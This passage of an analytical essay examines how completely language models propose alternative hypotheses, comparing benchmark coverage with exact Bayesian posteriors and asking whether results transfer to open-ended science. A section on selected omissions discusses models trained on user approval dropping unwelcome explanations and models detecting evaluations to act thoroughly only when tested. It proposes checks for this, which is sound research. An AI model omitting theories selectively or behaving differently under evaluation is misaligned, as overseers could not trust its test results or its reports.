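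The first five are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, while GPT-4o and Llama normally answer directly. The gap between the two groups is largest on six-variable graphs, where GPT-4o found only 7% of the admissible set, though 73% of its proposals were valid.

Even the best models missed many graphs in larger sets. With 160 admissible graphs, GPT-5 recovered 71.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.4% and Grok-4 57.7%. Each model made 160 proposals, all valid, so the shortfall came entirely from repeats. About 46 of GPT-5's proposals were graphs it had already given.

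### Listing with memory

Chen and colleagues describe the proposals as independent samples from a fixed prompt, but in their task description the model's input includes its earlier proposals. The conference version of the paper calls this procedure "memory-based". The scores therefore measure a growing list of proposals, not the model's probability for each theory.

The scores are too high to come from independent draws. For 160 graphs, the 63% average for uniform independent draws has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than three standard deviations above that average. On the block task, the chance of finding all 27 arrangements in 27 such draws is about one in 40 billion, but Grok-4 found them all almost every time.

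Grok-4 scored 57.7% on the 160 graphs, below the 63% average, so seeing its earlier answers did not even make up for its repeats. The fair standard for a model that can see its earlier answers is 100%, not 63%. By that standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did poorly on the 160 graphs, even though they beat any independent sampler on average.

### Invalid answers and repeats

Chen and colleagues attribute low coverage mainly to repeated proposals. This is right for the 160 graphs, but it seems wrong for the reasoning models on the hardest Boolean setting, which allows the full set of operators, judging by their own figures. Because each model makes as many proposals as there are admissible hypotheses, validity minus recovery is the share of proposals that fit the observations but added nothing to recovery. The table divides each model's proposals this way.

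| Model | Valid and added to recovery | Valid but added nothing | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 5% | 48% |
| Grok-4 | 37% | 4% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36% | 5% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 13% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 54% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 56% | 33% |

For GPT-4o and Llama, more than half of all proposals were valid but added nothing. The five reasoning models lost far more proposals to invalid answers. A scorer can easily discard an invalid answer, but each one uses up a proposal that could have supplied a missing theory.

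Most of these invalid answers were apparently malformed or empty replies, or repeats of earlier wrong answers. A new wrong expression would count as unique, but GPT-5's uniqueness was 49.9%, only two points above its recovery, so at most two points of its 35% of invalid answers can have been new expressions. One possible reason is that a model treats two expressions that compute the same function as the same theory, and so runs out of new theories before it has given every expression the benchmark counts as distinct.

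### When a preference for simple theories is correct

Chen and colleagues also sorted the hypotheses by complexity. On the hardest Boolean setting, they counted an expression with at most three operators as simple and one with four or five as complex. All seven models recovered 0% of the complex expressions. GPT-5 recovered 68% of the simple expressions and 48% of all admissible expressions, which implies that simple expressions make up about 70% of the admissible sets. Complex expressions account for about 30 of the 52 percentage points it missed, and simple ones for the other 22, so a preference for simplicity can't be the whole explanation.

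The zeros are slightly puzzling because about 4% of Grok-4's valid proposals were complex. If these had all been different and on the list, Grok-4 would have recovered about 5% of the complex expressions. Perhaps the proposals reduced to shorter canonical forms, or were not on the list.

The prior determines how serious the omission is. If each operator halves an expression's prior weight, every complex expression weighs at most half as much as any simple one, so the complex expressions, which make up 30% of the list, hold at most 18% of the posterior. A perfect posterior sampler would therefore propose them less often than their share of the list. Under a uniform prior, leaving them out would miss 30% of the posterior.

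The omission matters even less for predictions. Expressions with up to two operators from AND, OR and NOT can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two inputs. The other two, "exactly one input is 1" and its opposite, need four operators. Most complex expressions therefore compute a function that a simple expression also computes. If a scorer only needs to predict the offspring's trait, a model's omission of the longer expression matters only if that expression would have added prior weight to the function.

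It can still be reasonable to count the expressions separately. If the parts of an expression represent biological steps, two expressions with the same outputs could describe different mechanisms, and an experiment that measured an intermediate step could tell them apart. Similarly, Markov equivalent graphs agree on observations but not on interventions. A benchmark about mechanisms therefore needs a longer list than one about predictions, and readers need to know which kind of list was used to interpret a score.

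Causal graphs show more clearly which preferences a prior could justify. About 47% of the admissible six-variable graphs are simple, meaning they have three arrows or fewer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 proposed simple graphs in that proportion because they found nearly all the admissible graphs. Simple graphs made up 67% of Claude Opus 4's valid proposals and 93% of GPT-4o's. If these were independent draws from a posterior, Claude's proportion would fit a prior with a mild preference for simplicity, giving a simple graph about 2.3 times the weight of a complex one on average. GPT-4o's would need a ratio of 15. But no prior explains why GPT-4o found only 11% of even the simple graphs when it could see its earlier answers.

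*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) gives models synthetic reasoning problems with many valid explanations, and counts a hypothesis as high-quality only if it is both correct and as simple as possible. Models coped with simple scenarios but struggled to produce such hypotheses in more complex ones. Giving the same short answer again could therefore help a model on this test, but would count as a repeat in HypoSpace. Both tests are reasonable, because a user who wants one explanation and a scorer that averages over many need different things from a generator.

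Another approach is to estimate the language model's prior instead of assuming one. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) uses a number game, much like the example with 4 and 16, in which people and language models generalise from examples of a hidden set of numbers. It fits a Bayesian model with a free parameter for the preference for rules, such as "even numbers", over intervals, such as "10 to 20". If some value of that parameter reproduces a language model's answers, the language model may only have a different prior. Otherwise, the problem has another cause, such as how the language model uses the examples or averages over hypotheses.

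### Models that stop too early

In a follow-up test, Chen and colleagues gave three models a single Boolean observation with 40 admissible expressions and asked them to explain each hypothesis they considered. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23, Grok-4 found 22 and GPT-4o found nine. The models mostly worked upwards from expressions with few operators and neglected those with four or five, which made up most of the 40.

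GPT-4o's explanation contained phrases describing its list as complete, although it had missed 31 expressions. A scorer therefore can't treat a model's claim of completeness as evidence of coverage. The other two models wrote that they had given enough expressions, or that the possibilities were unlimited. The second reason would be correct if no length limit were stated, because Boolean expressions can be arbitrarily long. One observation leaves only eight functions, so even GPT-4o's nine expressions could in principle have covered every possible prediction. Chen and colleagues classified the reasons by keyword search, so these results are suggestive at best.

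### Newer models without memory

The HypoSpace figures describe models that are more than a year old. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on problems with many correct solutions. Its benchmark, ModeBench, covers graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles, algebra, Python programs and planning under constraints. A program checks each response and identifies which solution it gives. The solutions are different answers in some domains and different routes to the same answer in others.

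Unlike HypoSpace, ModeBench repeats the same prompt without showing the model its earlier answers, and the results are far worse. On 128 graph-colouring problems, all 1,024 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but the eight answers to each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. For a problem with six valid colourings, eight uniform draws would find about 4.6 of them on average. All seven models had an effective number of solutions below 1.5, on a scale where 1 means every correct answer is the same and 2 means an even split between two.

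Sampling more answers helped very little. When d'Aliberti and colleagues collected 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of different solutions levelled off far below the number available. The Python problems have several hundred known solutions on average, and the model found between one and four. In some domains the reference list may be incomplete, which would make the true coverage even lower.

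In graph colouring, a preference for simplicity can't justify always giving the same answer. Swapping two colours throughout a valid colouring gives another valid one of the same complexity, so any prior that ignores the names of the colours gives both the same weight. The task only requires a correct colouring, though, so a model that always gives the same one has done what it was asked. It would still be a poor generator for a system that relies on repeated fresh calls.

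*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes a system that prompts a language model for programs that fit some examples, then approximates the posterior with a weighted set of the sampled programs. The system counts programs with the same behaviour together, even if their code differs. The paper proves guarantees for the exact posterior and treats the language model as a practical approximation whose quality affects efficiency. If the model kept returning one behaviour, as on ModeBench, the weighted set would contain only that behaviour.

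### Omitted solutions that a model can still produce

If a model never gives a particular solution, it may be unable to produce it, or it may be able to but favor others. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, separated these two cases using puzzles with known solutions. In the main task, each of five items must be matched with a different one of five values, and a list of exclusions leaves exactly two, four or six valid assignments. They sent each puzzle to four open-weight models 32 times, then added facts that ruled out all but one solution, which they had chosen.

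When a puzzle had six solutions, the most common one made up 58% to 72% of a model's valid answers. Drawing solutions uniformly would give about 26% rather than one sixth, because chance makes some solutions more common than others. When the added facts pointed to a particular solution, the models produced it 95% to 100% of the time on average, however rare it had been before. This shows that lack of ability does not explain why solutions were missing from the first 32 answers, but the models may still not have considered them the first time, since the added facts also make the puzzle easier.

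The most common answer to a puzzle was partly predictable. Hou and Tang compared the models' answers with those of a simple search that fills in the item with the fewest remaining options first, tries values in the order the prompt lists them, and stops at the first complete solution. On new puzzles, this search predicted the most common answer 63% to 69% of the time for the three main models, compared with 21% for a uniform guess. Reversing the order of the values raised the share of answers that matched the search's new solution by 42 to 49 percentage points.

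This suggests an easy remedy of changing the presentation between calls. Shuffling the puzzle and its labels, then translating the answers back, raised the effective share of solutions in use by 26 to 42 percentage points on this task. This helped more than telling the model to choose at random or modestly raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. The higher temperature also made some models less accurate. d'Aliberti and colleagues likewise found that a higher temperature can reveal more solutions but sometimes lowers accuracy. Shuffling would also work for causal graphs if a program renamed the variables and reordered the observations before each call.

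Using several models is another option, but the evidence is mixed. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that two models together covered more solutions than either one alone, because different models have different favourites. Hou and Tang found that pairs of their main models had the same favourite on 63% to 81% of the puzzles, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. A second model would therefore add a new favourite on only 19% to 37% of the puzzles, and would require another full set of calls.

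### How training narrows the proposals

Part of the narrowing comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Every correct answer earns the same reward, but the model trains on its own samples, so a solution that is slightly more common at first is reinforced more often and becomes more common still. As other solutions become rarer, they influence training less. The graph sampler that produced W → R only once in a million runs had the same problem.

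d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the effect by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three versions of the method in five domains. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. Afterwards the number was as low as 22.

The proposed remedy is to store one example of each solution the model finds during training and to train on all the stored solutions equally. This raised both accuracy and diversity across three model sizes. It can't help with solutions the model never finds. Equal weighting also targets a uniform distribution, so training a generator to match a non-uniform posterior would require weighting each theory by its posterior probability.

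### Predictions compared with an exact posterior

HypoSpace, ModeBench and the puzzles all use lists without probabilities. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* uses an exact posterior with a prior that favours short programs. Its main reference covers 86 million programs of up to 13 instructions. In one task, the model sees example inputs and outputs from a hidden program and must predict the output for a new input. In the other, it predicts the next symbol of a program's output. Both tasks compare the model's predictions with the average prediction of all the programs, so they don't test which programs the model would propose.

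The benchmark scored 46 models on how closely their probabilities matched the posterior. A perfect match scores 1, and a rule that gives 0, 1 and "end of output" equal probability at every step scores 0.5. All but one model scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.33, even though 86% of its final answers were correct. Larger models gave more correct answers, but the study found no clear link between size and closeness to the posterior.

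Of the models' wrong answers, 41% were copies of an output from the examples, and the share rose to 70% after eight examples. Only 2.8% were the most probable answer under the posterior, which is what a model would give if it relied too heavily on short programs, so excessive simplicity was not the main problem here either. Even after eight examples, the models gave the true answer an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.999 under the exact posterior.

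The prompts never described the programming language or the prior, so a model could score badly on these distances even if it reasoned well from a different prior. In the next-symbol task, 89% of the distance came from predictions about when the output would end, and the benchmark's selection of tasks distorted that part. Scoring only the 0s and 1s left 69 of 80 runs further from the posterior than the simple rule, but it changed the ranking of the models almost completely. The reported declines after instruction tuning, from 0.47 to 0.39 for one model and from 0.45 to 0.31 for another, depend on the original ranking, so they only weakly support the idea that later training harms a model's probabilities.

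The language models also switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the exact posterior did, relative to the number of tasks they newly solved. This is harder to explain by a difference in priors. The data contain no noise, so a new example can only remove wrong programs, and the posterior probability of the true program never falls under any prior. A Bayesian reasoner can still switch from a right answer to a wrong one if the example removes some of the programs that supported the right answer. The exact posterior made such a switch once for every nine tasks it newly solved, and it always recovered by the last example. The language models made one for about every two tasks they newly solved. In 24% of the cases where a model had found the right answer at some point, its answer after eight examples was wrong.

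The paper proposes repeating the test after telling models the language, the prior and the length limit. This would distinguish errors caused by an unfamiliar prior from errors caused by poor updating. The same prompt could also test a model as a theory generator. Researchers could ask for one program at a time, each in a fresh conversation, group the programs by behaviour and compare each group's frequency with its exact posterior probability.

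## Whether coverage in small languages carries over to open-ended generation

A generator that does well in a small language may still miss most explanations when theories can have any length and use any concept. Simple algebra gives limits on how much it can miss, but they depend on a number that nobody can compute for open-ended theories.

### The bound on total coverage

Let $s$ be the share of the full posterior that belongs to theories in the small language, and $c$ the fraction of that share that the generator covers. The generator then covers $sc$ of the full posterior inside the small language. Outside it, the generator may cover anything from none to all of the remaining $1-s$, so

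$$sc\;\le\;\text{total coverage}\;\le\;sc+1-s$$

If $c=0.95$ and $s=0.3$, total coverage is between 0.285 and 0.985. The gap between these limits is $1-s$ for any score, and even a perfect score would only raise the lower limit to 0.3. A bad score means the generator misses at least $s(1-c)$ of the full posterior, which is 15% when $c=0.5$ and $s=0.3$.

We can compute $s$ if we can also sum over the larger language. In the number example, allowing two properties joined by "and" adds two new sets that contain both 4 and 16: {4, 8, 16} and {2, 4, 8, 16}. If all six sets have the same prior, the original four hold 41% of the posterior. A third draw of 8 lowers that to 33%, because the new sets are small, which makes the draw more probable under them. The share therefore depends on the data and on the prior of theories outside the small language.

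For open-ended theories, nobody has a list of those outside the small language or an agreed prior for them. Finding a good outside theory lowers the upper limit on $s$. The set {4, 8, 16} alone shows that $s$ is at most 0.52 after the first two draws. But searching can't give a useful lower limit, because the next theory might outweigh everything found so far. With discrete data, no likelihood exceeds 1, so the total weight of the outside theories can't exceed their total prior. If that prior is 1% and the small language's theories have a total weight of one in a million, this guarantees only that $s$ is at least 0.0001.

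The bound also assumes that $c$ stays the same when the prompt no longer specifies the grammar. A language model might propose most of the causal graphs on five variables when asked for such graphs, but none of them when asked only what explains the data. Any conclusion stronger than the bound needs evidence that the generator behaves similarly in both settings.

### Reasons to expect transfer

Many failures in small languages have causes that don't depend on size. In any language, a generator needs many draws to find a theory it gives little probability. Other causes get worse with size. A graph sampler that doesn't correct for the number of construction paths favours the graph with every possible edge over the empty one by a factor of 3.6 million on five variables and 1.3 trillion on six. Poor exploration also matters more in larger languages because they contain more theories.

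This argument works only if we have identified the right cause, which is difficult even in a small language. Chen and colleagues tried to correct their models' preference for short Boolean expressions by asking separately for expressions of each length. Grok-4's recovery of complex expressions rose from 0% to 17%, but DeepSeek-R1's overall recovery fell from 26% to 6%. If a preference for short expressions had been the whole problem, the change should have helped both models. Some failures may also come from the benchmark itself, such as its rules for which Boolean expressions count as different.

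A series of growing languages can show whether a problem is getting worse. Chen and colleagues' block task provides one, with average recovery in percent:

| Admissible arrangements | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78.1 |
| 27 | 98.8 | 95.1 | 99.8 | 48.7 |
| 125 | 75.2 | 64.8 | 79.2 | – |

All three models would have looked like perfect generators in a test that stopped at nine arrangements. Recovery clearly trends downward, but the first three rows are a poor guide to how far it falls in the fourth. The ranking of models doesn't carry over reliably either. Grok-4 did best of the three on 125 block arrangements and worst on 160 causal graphs.

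*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) measures the share of known human solution methods that a model finds in 32 attempts at a competition mathematics problem. A model trained with the paper's method found the same share as the original model on 16 of 20 problems, and a larger share on the other four, which were the most complex. A test using only the easier problems would have shown no difference.

If a generator fails where everything is checkable, it is reasonable to require other evidence before trusting it elsewhere. The failure is a weaker basis for predicting that it will also fail elsewhere, because a language model may contain a great deal of information about cell biology and very little about an invented grammar. Failing the test removes one reason to trust the model's biological hypotheses, but it doesn't show that they are narrow.

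Chen and colleagues included one case with real data on six yeast genes. The observations are which single and double gene deletions kill the cell, and the hypotheses are Boolean rules. GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every valid hypothesis, while Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B found none. All the scores are multiples of one seventh, which suggests only seven hypotheses fitted the data. Real measurements make the test more relevant to biology, but the theory language is still small and fixed.

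### Reasons for doubt

Chen and colleagues write that HypoSpace "does not claim to evaluate real-world scientific discovery". They describe it as a controlled test of some parts of discovery, such as checking hypotheses against observations and searching through combinations. Yet they recommend using its scores to choose models for discovery systems, and treat low recovery as a sign that a deployed model may miss alternatives. That advice is sound only if results on the test carry over to some extent to real science, and the yeast case is too small to establish that they do.

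Letting the evaluator choose the language is a problem because a generator may do well on causal graphs and badly on equations, and a developer could report only the favourable result. Choosing the language at random after the generator is finished would prevent this. But the choice would still be limited to languages that somebody knows how to enumerate, and those may be easier in similar ways.

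A model can also do well in a small language by listing every theory. In the block task, it can go through all 27 arrangements in order. There is no such procedure for listing every explanation of a disease. Asking for one theory per fresh conversation makes listing less useful, and a language with more than $10^{41}$ theories makes it impossible. Listing is still a legitimate strategy if the system will use the generator on problems where listing works.

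The model may also have been trained on the test. The code for HypoSpace is public, so a developer could train a model to score well on similar tasks. Evaluators can check for this by building a new language with unfamiliar symbols after training has finished. If coverage is much lower in the new language, that would suggest the old score reflected familiarity.

New concepts are harder to test because every theory in an enumerated language combines symbols that the evaluator supplied, while an open-ended explanation may need a variable nobody has recorded or a mechanism nobody has named. An evaluator can run a limited test by enumerating a large language but describing only part of it to the generator. For example, the prompt could mention only the recorded variables, while the data came from a graph with an unrecorded common cause. This would show whether the generator ever adds a variable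 of its own, but not whether it would come up with a concept that the evaluator also lacks.

### Accidental and selected omissions

Omissions can be accidental, as in the arguments so far, but training could also favour an omission because of its effects. If users rate a system higher when it never suggests they caused their own problem, training on those ratings may teach it to leave out such explanations, even if nobody intended that.

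Suppose five theories imply that an action is harmful. A generator that omits each theory independently with probability 10% misses all five only once in 100,000 cases. A second generator always omits those five and no others. If the five theories hold 1% of the posterior on an ordinary test, the second generator covers 99% of the posterior and the first about 90%, so the more dangerous generator scores higher.

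Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that training Scientist AI should not select omissions in this way. Training fits the Predictor to a fixed data set and never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. These harms also require many coordinated errors, which would rarely arise by chance. Any link between what training rewards and what causes harm would then be accidental.

The argument gives a good reason to treat a system trained this way differently from one trained on user approval. But one missing concept can cause many errors in the same direction without any coordination. If a generator never proposes that a sensor might be faulty, it will make related mistakes on every question about that sensor. The Explainer's omissions could have this effect wherever the Predictor relies on its proposals. Bengio and colleagues could reply that training doesn't push these mistakes towards harm,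 but how much protection this gives would have to be measured.

Coverage in small languages may also fail to carry over because the model recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. A puzzle about variables called A, B and C looks like a test, so a model could be thorough on such puzzles but selective in open-ended generation.

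One way to test for selective omission is to present the same formal problem with different stories. The variables in a causal graph could be parts of a harmless machine in one version and steps in an industrial accident in the other. If the prior is the same, so is the exact posterior, and any systematic difference in coverage must come from the story. The variable names need some care, because names like "rain" and "wet pavement" suggest a causal direction and so give a reason to depart from the shared prior. A model that detects that both versions are tests could pass and still omit theories selectively elsewhere, so this check can reveal selective omission but can't rule it out.

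### Repetition without a complete list

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generators also repeat themselves outside small languages, using scientific theories about artificial intelligence. Its system, Theorizer, reads up to 100 papers on a question and proposes theories made up of one or more laws. The paper compares Theorizer with the same language model, GPT-4.1, generating theories without the papers.

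When asked the same question repeatedly, the model working from memory soon produced only duplicates. Theories based on papers had fewer duplicates. Each method also produced some theories that the other missed. After 40 theories, 32% of the laws from one method had no duplicate among those from the other.

This resembles the repetition on ModeBench, but the evidence is less exact. The duplicate analysis covered nine questions, and another language model judged which laws were the same. Jansen and colleagues generated their accuracy-focused theories at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly the same each time. If the analysis included those theories, the low temperature may explain some of the duplicates. Without a complete list of good theories, it is also unclear whether the model had found them all or had stopped finding new ones.

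Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested models on questions for which partial lists of answers exist. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but the models shown in the paper gave only Euclid's in ten attempts each. The paper also asked ten models to write about well-known members of various professions. Together, the models named 2% to 24% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list, depending on the profession.

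Models named between 1.9 and 4 different people on average when they got the same prompt ten times in fresh calls. Every model named more when asked for ten people at once, or when told which names it had already used. So the difference between fresh calls and a growing list seems to carry over from the small languages. The coverage figures are harder to interpret, because a request for a famous physicist justifies preferring Einstein to most people on the list.

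### How much similarity to expect

Where there isn't even a partial list, researchers often measure how similar the answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended prompts and converted their answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

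Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for all answer pairs under one sampling method, so some excess similarity remains, but less than the original comparison suggested. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its original baseline, random pairs of answers, as only a guide to the scale.

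The same dispute shows why an exact posterior is useful. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time. That may be a failure of the models, or it may match how often people use this very old metaphor. We can't tell which, because we have no exact probability for rivers to compare it with. In the Boolean example, we know that 0.5 is too high for the function x because its exact posterior probability is 0.389.

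Human answers are one possible substitute. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares the distributions of human and model responses and looks for patterns in the human texts that models miss. But people also overlook explanations, and collecting their unaided answers is getting harder. Schaeffer and colleagues dropped a small pilot study because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

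### Which scientific hypotheses are missing

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared hypotheses from 26 language models with those of scientists. Each model received the background and the unsolved question from a recent preprint, but not its hypotheses. Models without a reasoning stage gave similar hypotheses, while reasoning models covered a wider range. Reasoning models also cover a wider range in HypoSpace, which is modest evidence that their advantage carries over to open-ended generation. However, a wide range could include many poor hypotheses, and the study has no list of admissible ones to check them against.

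Every model proposed null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or no difference, less often than the scientists did. GPT-4o seemed to show the opposite tendency in the small causal graphs, where it strongly favoured graphs with few arrows. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another. The two tasks aren't equivalent, since a model can leave out an arrow by doing nothing but has to state a null hypothesis explicitly. Still, the graph results alone might have led someone to expect too many null hypotheses in open-ended science.

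Bao and colleagues also asked the preprints' authors to rate the hypotheses, and 6,749 scientists took part. Automated judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists', at 0.35 or below for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. No program can check each proposal in open-ended science, so even their validity is uncertain.

### Attempts to widen the proposals

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, suggest that models repeat familiar ideas partly because they know too much about the task. They gave five models either full or limited descriptions of 12 scientific and technical problems and generated 112 proposals for each combination. Their originality score, which falls as more proposals express the same idea, was 0.955 with limited information and 0.926 with full information. This means a typical idea came up about 1.2 times in 112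 proposals with limited information and 1.4 times with full information. With the weakest of three other prompts, it came up about 6.7 times, so the wording of the prompt mattered more than the amount of information.

A generator can help approximate a posterior without seeing all the data, because it only proposes theories and the scorer weighs them against the data. In the Boolean example, if the generator ignored the observation and sampled from the prior, 18% of its proposals would not fit the observation. It would still propose x OR y 9% of the time, so that function would be available if later observations ruled out the others. Researchers could test this in a small language by hiding some observations from the generator and measuring how much of the exact posterior its proposals then cover.

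Xu and colleagues also trained a model to discard half of the proposals before the resource-intensive tests. It discarded 18% of the most useful 5%, so selection lost some of the best proposals the generator had found. The model had learned from about 40,000 earlier proposals on the same tasks, which would not be available for a new problem.

Access to the literature reduced duplicates in Jansen and colleagues' study. In *AGENTIDEABENCH*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that letting models search for papers, instead of giving them a fixed set, made their hypotheses more feasible and specific but did not significantly change their originality. These results are compatible because Mo and colleagues measured originality against earlier research, not against the same model's other proposals, and a model could produce 40 different hypotheses that are all close to published work.

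### The same models in both settings

The most direct evidence would come from testing the same generators on problems with a complete list of answers and on open-ended problems. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 language models in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, but they used general questions, not scientific theories. One set had 23 questions with fixed lists of answers, such as the countries of North America. Two other sets had open-ended prompts, such as requests for a joke.

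| Type of question | Best model overall | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lists | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% |
| Open-ended, curated | Qwen3 14B | 47.0% |
| Open-ended, from real users | OLMo 2 1B | 23.8% |

A different model came first each time. The fixed lists were also too easy to help much in choosing a model, because no model led by more than 5% on any question.

The 96.9% and 23.8% scores measure different things, so the fall between them doesn't measure lost coverage. On the fixed lists, the score is the share of correct answers found. On open-ended prompts, it is the sum of the quality ratings of the different answers, divided by the highest possible total. On a test set of real users' prompts, the best model gave an average of 42.6 different answers out of 50, so most of its shortfall came from low quality ratings. The study is good evidence that rankings can change between settings,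 but it can't show how much of the open-ended answer space any model missed.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) also uses two settings to test a method for making a model's answers more diverse. It measures coverage on questions with finite lists of answers, but on reasoning problems it measures the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. A model could improve on the second measure without finding more than one solution to any problem.

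Mo and colleagues compared 28 models on two versions of an open-ended task. The controlled version gave models a fixed set of papers, and the freer version let them search for their own. Models that did better in the controlled version also tended to gain more from searching, with a correlation of 0.69. But the scores of the eight strongest models spanned 0.39 points in the controlled version and 1.39 points in the freer one. These scores measure quality, not coverage, but they show that a controlled test can be informative about models and still hide large differences between the best ones.

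No study seems to have measured the same theory generators both against exact posteriors and on open-ended scientific problems, so the evidence for transfer is indirect for theories. In both settings, models repeat themselves across fresh calls and reasoning models perform better. Rankings of individual models and preferences for particular kinds of theory may not carry over.

### Tests that could connect the settings

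Causal graphs on 15 to 25 variables are a useful step between small enumerated languages and open-ended generation, because dynamic programming can compute the evidence without listing every graph. There are more than $10^{41}$ graphs on 15 variables, so a language model can't have enumerated or memorised them all. Researchers could give the model data, collect 100 different proposals and add up their exact posterior probabilities. Even a good generator may get a tiny total if the posterior is spread over millions of graphs, so they should compare it with the total for 100 different graphs from an exact sampler. Repeating this with 5, 10, 15 and 20 variables would show whether the gap between the two totals grows with the number of variables. The calculation is demanding at 25 variables, however, and the theories still consist only of arrows between given variables.

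Planted theories can go beyond arrows. The evaluator draws a theory from a known prior, simulates data from it and checks whether the generator proposes it. Given the data $D$, the planted theory $\tau^*$ is a random draw from the exact posterior. If $S(D)$ is the set of theories that the generator proposes, then

$$\Pr\big(\tau^*\in S(D)\big)=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_{\tau\in S(D)}P(\tau\mid D)\Big]$$

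The right side is the average posterior mass that the generator reaches. We can therefore estimate its average coverage from the share of planted theories it finds, without listing the theories or computing the evidence. If it finds 150 of 200, the estimate is 75%, with a standard error of about three percentage points. If it finds all 200, we can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1.5% of the posterior mass on average.

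This test works for any language from which the evaluator can sample theories and simulate data, including long programs and detailed models of a cell. It is probably the most promising of these tests, but the result applies only to the evaluator's prior, because the test never plants a theory that the evaluator's system would never write. The evaluator also has to recognise the planted theory when the generator words it differently, perhaps by checking whether the two versions predict the same results in new experiments.

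Real discoveries can serve as planted theories if the generator has no access to them. Jansen and colleagues tested their theories' predictions against 4,554 papers that appeared later. For accuracy-focused theories based on the literature, about 90% of the relevant evidence supported the predictions, and 51% of the laws had at least one relevant later paper. They call the 51% "recall", but measuring how many later findings the theories anticipated would require starting from the findings in the new papers and checking which ones the system had proposed. Published findings are a biased sample, however, and would contain few of the null results that Bao and colleagues found missing.

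Comparing independent generators needs no known truth at all. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If two generators find $n_1$ and $n_2$ valid theories and share $m$ of them, the same method estimates the total as

$$M\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two generators each find 40 theories and 10 of those are the same, the estimated total is 160. The estimate assumes that a theory found by one generator is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Language models violate this assumption because they often assign high probability to the same theories.

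For example, suppose there are 100 valid theories, 20 obvious and 80 obscure. Each of two generators finds all the obvious ones and, independently, a tenth of the obscure ones, so each finds 28 on average. They share about 20.8. The formula then gives a total of about 38, so each generator seems to cover 74% of the valid theories when it actually covers 28%. In Jansen and colleagues' work, 68% of laws had duplicates across the two methods, a figure that could overstate coverage in the same way.

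Low overlap is more informative than high overlap because, if the theories are valid, it shows that each generator misses many that the other finds. Small languages could also help correct the estimate of the total number of theories. Researchers could run the same two generators on languages of increasing size, compare the estimated total with the true one, and see how the error changes. If the estimate is consistently a half or a third of the true total in these languages, it is probably too low on an open-ended problem as well, although the size of the error may differ.
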